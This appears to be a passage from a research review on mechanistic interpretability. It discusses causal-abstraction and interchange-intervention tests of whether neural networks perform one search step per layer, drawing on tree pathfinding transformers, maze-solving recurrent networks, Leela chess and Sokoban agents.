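Tick 1 of step 0 is the network's second tick, while tick 1 of step 5 is its seventeenth. A push that first becomes readable at "tick 1" could therefore have taken two ticks of computation or seventeen.

The replacement test suggests that the total number of ticks matters more than what the agent does during them. Pacing for *N* steps and standing still for *N* steps both give the network 3*N* ticks, and in most levels the agent then behaves the same way for a long time. This holds only while no box moves. A push changes the board, and the network removes each completed move from its plan, so a plan after 30 ticks of waiting cannot be compared with one after ten steps of play. Identifying when a push appears in the plan therefore requires the environment step, the tick and a record of what the agent has already done.

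## Networks whose search steps do match their layers

Some small networks trained to find paths carry out one search step in each layer. Researchers showed this by swapping activations between inputs and checking the result against a written-out algorithm. The findings about Leela and the Sokoban agents have not yet passed a test this strict.

### Swapping one variable

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. A researcher writes down an algorithm with named variables and assigns each variable to a place in the network. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if changing the activations at each place always has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

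The researcher tests this with an *interchange intervention*. They run the network on one input, replace its activations at the chosen place with those it produced for a second input, and let it finish its computation.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose it adds the first two, stores their sum somewhere, and then adds the third. On the input (1, 2, 3) it outputs 6, and on (4, 5, 6) it outputs 15. If the researcher copies the stored sum from the second run into the first, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

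Neither input gives 12 by itself, which makes the test much stricter than most of the patching on Leela. A drop in the correct move's probability shows that something important changed, but many kinds of damage would cause such a drop, while few would produce exactly 12. Probes provide even weaker evidence. Geiger and colleagues construct a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output.

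Real networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) therefore measures partial matches by *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of activation swaps that give the output the algorithm predicts. To time a search step, a researcher can repeat the swap at every layer and see which layers give the predicted output.

### A path in three steps

Suppose a network receives a tree and must choose which branch to take from the root R to reach a goal. One algorithm starts at the goal and climbs towards the root, one node at a time:

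*v*₀ = goal, and *v*ₖ = parent of *v*ₖ₋₁

The first tree has the branches R → A → B → C → G, R → D → E → F → J and R → M → N → K. If the goal is G, three steps back from G lead to C, B and A, so the network should go to A. A second tree has the branch R → J → E → K → L. If the goal is L, the steps lead to K, E and J, so the network should go to J.

The hypothesis is that layer *k* computes *v*ₖ. To test it for layer 2, we run the network on the first tree but replace the node stored after layer 2 with the one stored there when the network runs on the second tree. If the network follows the algorithm, this replaces B with E, and layer 3 should then look up E's parent in the first tree and output D.

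| Answer after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| D | Layer 2 had taken two steps, and layer 3 took the third |
| A | The swapped activations did not affect the answer |
| J | The search had finished by layer 2, so the swap carried over the second tree's answer |
| M | Layer 2 had taken only one step, so the search continued from K |

The two trees must connect E to different parents. If they were the same tree with different goals, continuing from the swapped node would lead to the second run's own answer, and we couldn't tell a continued search from a copied answer.

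### One edge per layer

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a transformer on nearly this task. The network has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. Each prompt lists the edges of a random binary tree with 16 nodes, followed by a goal and the root. The network must write the path from root to goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it did this without error on 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

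For each node it writes, the network must work out in a single pass which child leads to the goal. The first layer prepares the search by copying each edge's start node to the position of its end node, so that one position holds both. A probe for the whole edge has an F1 score of 0.11 at that position before the layer and 1.00 after it. The layer also copies the goal to the last position of the prompt, where the network makes its prediction.

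Each later layer can then climb one edge. Its attention head finds the edge that ends at the current node and copies that edge's starting node to the last position. The five layers after the first can together climb up to five edges. Brinkmann and colleagues count layers from one, so the head in layer ℓ should write the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal.

They tested this by *causal scrubbing*, a swap that should leave the network's behavior unchanged. For each head, they took two trees that have the same node at the relevant height above the goal but otherwise differ. They then replaced the head's output on one tree with its output on the other and measured how much of the network's performance survived:

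share recovered = (loss after swap − loss of random guessing) / (normal loss − loss of random guessing)

For paths of up to five edges, the share was close to 100%, so the identity of that one node is almost all that matters in the head's output.

A head whose output the network didn't use would also pass this test, though not the D-or-J test, because swapping that output would change nothing. That explanation is unlikely here, because the attention patterns are sharp enough for the researchers to tell which edge each head uses.

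Layer by layer, the network traces the path backward from the goal, finding the node next to the goal first and the node it is about to write last. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) explains why this order suits trees. Each node has only one parent, so moving up the tree never requires a choice, whereas moving down may require choosing among several children. A chess position can usually arise from many earlier positions, so Leela would not get the same advantage from working backward.

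### When the path is too long

If the goal is more than five edges away, one climb can't reach the current node, so the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores the results at positions it no longer uses for anything else, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions *register tokens*.

The last layers then join overlapping pieces of path. For example, the last position may hold B → C → G while a register token holds A → E → B. Joining them takes the search up two edges at once.

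A probe could read the stored pieces after layer 4 with an F1 score of about 0.93. Replacing the register tokens' activations at that point had no effect on paths of up to four edges and very little on paths of five. Performance dropped sharply on longer paths, as expected if only those paths need the stored pieces.

As a fallback, the network's last two layers identify the current node's children and favour those that are not dead ends. A probe for the children scores zero after layer 4 and about 0.98 after layer 6. On long paths, the first four layers still behave as before, but the last two heads no longer climb one edge each, so even in this network search steps match layers only up to a certain distance.

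### Searches that double their reach

A transformer can also search faster than one step per layer. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on directed graphs without cycles. Given a start and a goal, the network had to name the next node on a path between them.

In this algorithm, each node's position stores the set of nodes reachable from it. If node 3 is reachable from node 1, and node 5 from node 3, one layer can combine the two sets and record that node 5 is reachable from node 1. The network does this for all nodes at once. Each layer can therefore double the distance covered, from one edge to two, then four, then eight, whereas Brinkmann's network climbs one edge at a time.

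Saparov and colleagues established this by setting attention weights one at a time to zero or to a large value and recording which changes affected the output or the important weights in later layers. They did this for 2,000 inputs and rebuilt the chain of operations behind each answer. Using the same analysis, they found the algorithm in most of the well-trained networks' answers but not in those of an untrained network.

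The trained networks often combined smaller sets than they could have. The researchers explain that the networks had more layers than they needed, so training gave them no reason to double their reach every time. The layer number therefore gives only a maximum for how far the search has come. Two steps can appear in the same layer, and the same step can appear in different layers for different graphs.

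A network that doubles its reach at each layer can search without following a one-step-per-layer rule. Three doublings extend its reach from one move to eight, enough for a seven-move line. In Leela, information about the 3rd, 5th and 7th moves passes through the same head in layer 12. So the lack of a separate layer for each move is weak evidence that Leela doesn't search.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this result for depth-first search, which follows one route until it fails and then backtracks. Two layers are enough for an efficient search, and each further layer can double how far ahead the network checks before a move. This describes what a transformer can do, but Saparov and colleagues found that training rarely succeeded on larger graphs, and that making the network bigger did not help.

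### One task, two schedules

Two networks can also solve the same problem on different schedules. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) asked transformers which node in a 16-node cycle lies a given number of hops from the start. One network ran the same four layers eight times, rather like a DRC agent's ticks. The other ran 32 different layers once each, more like Leela.

On four-hop questions, probes found successive nodes a few layers apart in the repeating network. That network reached the answer by layer 16 of its 32 layer computations. In the other network, probes found no node beyond the start in the first 25 layers. All three intermediate nodes and the answer became readable between layers 26 and 30.

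This schedule depended on more than the architecture. When the researchers also trained layers 8, 16 and 24 to predict the answer, the second network developed a similar staircase with uneven steps. The repeating network's pace depended on how many repetitions it had.

Sesodia and colleagues also swapped activations between two prompts after a given repetition and concluded that the network uses the intermediate nodes for its answer. In their main version, the prompts have the same cycle but different starts. If both prompts ask for the same number of hops, continuing from the swapped state and copying the second prompt's answer give the same result, so they also ran swaps between prompts with different cycles.

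Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, separated the two explanations using graph-walking networks that run two layers six times. In one run, the network is at C, and an edge leads from C to D. In another run, it is at A and should go to B, but that graph also has an edge from C to E. Copying only a head's attention pattern, which determines where the head reads, from the first run into the second should make the second run read its own graph's edge from C and answer E. Copying the head's complete output should instead carry over D.

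The network answered E in 77.8% of the first kind of swap and D in 80.9% of the second. E is the important result because neither run alone would have produced it. The experiment is limited because the researchers first adjusted the network's state so that it would take exactly one step, and they counted only cases where it had correctly represented the current and next nodes.

Without that adjustment, a repetition did not always advance the walk by one step. In a network with eight repetitions for eight-step walks, some walks advanced mostly one node per repetition and others mostly two. Reusing the same weights, as a DRC agent does at every tick, therefore doesn't guarantee a fixed number of search steps per repetition.

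### Filling dead ends in a maze

Maze-solving networks are closer to the Sokoban agents because they also work on a grid. *Dead-end filling* is a simple way to solve a maze that has no loops. At each step, it fills every open square that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the target. The squares still open at the end form the route.

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran et al., 2024) compared dead-end filling with DT-Net, a recurrent convolutional network trained on 9 × 9 mazes. Their final outputs agreed on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes. On mazes with loops, dead-end filling fails because it leaves the loops in place, and DT-Net made the same mistakes.

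DT-Net doesn't fully match dead-end filling, though. When the researchers stopped requiring mazes to start at a dead end, its accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would still work. Matching final outputs also doesn't show that the network takes the same steps as the algorithm. Knutson and colleagues call agreement at each iteration a stronger test and cite earlier work that offers some evidence of such agreement.

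*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a forum post from FAR.AI, shows what such agreement might look like. Its author trained the same kind of network on 9 × 9 mazes and plotted its output over 40 iterations on a 33 × 33 maze. Negative values appear at dead ends and spread along the corridors, passing a junction only after all but one of its branches are filled. The author matched the plots to dead-end filling by eye, on a single maze and without intervening on the network. *NeuralSolver* (2024) reports a similar inward movement in another recurrent solver, whose activations settle last around the player.

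If DT-Net closely follows dead-end filling, its iterations match the algorithm's steps but, as in Sokoban, not the order of moves along the route. The algorithm fills a square after a delay that depends on the square's distance from a dead end, so the first and last squares of the correct route may become certain at the same iteration or in either order.

### The missing test in chess

In an interchange test on Leela, researchers should replace what the network stores about the 3rd move and predict which 1st move it will then choose. No published study seems to have done this. Sandmann and colleagues, like Jenner and colleagues before them, measured how much the correct move's log-odds fell. Lin and colleagues added features to a newer Leela network and measured how a given move's probability changed.

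The test needs two matched positions. In the first, Leela plays move X because its follow-up on square *p* works. Another move, Y, fails only because its follow-up on square *q* doesn't work. In the second position, the follow-up on *q* works and the one on *p* doesn't, but the best first move is Z rather than X or Y.

The researcher would run Leela on the first position and, at one layer, replace the vectors for *p* and *q* with those from the second. If those squares hold the results of the follow-ups, Leela should play Y. If it played Z, the swap would have carried over the move chosen in the second position. If it still played X, the swapped information would have had too little effect at that layer.

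Neither *p* nor *q* should be a starting or target square of X, Y or Z, because the policy head reads those squares directly. The two positions should also have the same kinds of piece available for the follow-ups. Otherwise the swap might change Leela's representation of the present board as well as of the future move.

A researcher could reasonably look for suitable pairs among positions with two rival lines, like the 609 that Cruz collected. If information about the follow-up is spread over several squares or mixed with other facts, they could use a *distributed* interchange intervention, as defined in *Causal Abstraction*. This method expresses the activations in new coordinates and then swaps only some of those coordinates.

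Repeating the swap at every layer would supply the missing timing. The first layer where the swap makes Leela switch to Y would show when the follow-up's result is ready on its square, and the last would show when other squares have received the information they use from it. In the older Leela network, the effect should weaken around L12, where L12H12 passes the information on. The researcher should also read the preferred move after L13, since the network's final layer sometimes overrides a correct solution.

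Swaps near the output need extra care. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes transformers trained on several versions of the board game Othello. Converting their activations from one version's rules to another's worked well in layers 1 to 7, because later layers continued the computation under the new rules. In layer 8, the last, the same conversion only relabelled the output and worked less well as the game went on. A late swap in Leela could likewise produce Y without showing anything about how the network uses the 3rd move.

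To test for one step per layer, the researcher would then swap the 5th move's content. If Leela works backward from that move, the swap should first change which 3rd move it stores and only later change the 1st. Even a successful test would not rule out p.b.'s objection that Leela may only recognise long patterns.

### The missing test in Sokoban

The Sokoban studies have come closer. Bush and colleagues changed the agent's route by writing arrows into its memory, and Taufeeque and colleagues inserted nearly complete routes that the network then finished. The remaining test is to take a partial path from one level, insert it into another at a single tick, and predict which squares the network will add at each later tick.

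The first level should offer two routes from a box to a target, and the inserted piece should belong to the route that the agent would not choose by itself. In the second level, different walls should make the same piece continue in a different direction. If the network extends the inserted piece, the path should follow the walls of the first level, and the agent should then push the box along the new route. Both runs should use thinking steps so that neither board changes while the paths grow.

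The length of the inserted piece helps predict when the route will be complete. Suppose four squares are missing between the piece and the box. If the route grows from one end by one square per tick, it should be complete four ticks later. If it grows from both ends at that speed, two ticks should be enough. Inserting a longer piece at the same tick should make the route complete sooner by a predictable amount. If it doesn't, the network probably isn't building on the inserted squares.

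The network may also erase the inserted piece, because it receives the board again at every tick and can restart its original route. Schwarzschild (*Deep Thinking Systems*, 2023) found that recurrent networks that reread their input recover quickly from disturbances on a simple bit-string task. The swap should therefore also replace the original route, in both memory states and all three layers. Otherwise, a failed swap could mean only that the original route overrode the inserted piece.

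The Sokoban test allows a more detailed prediction than the chess test, because the extension kernels that Taufeeque and colleagues found can be used to predict which squares should come next. Nobody has found a comparable rule for how Leela would get from a 5th move to a 3rd.
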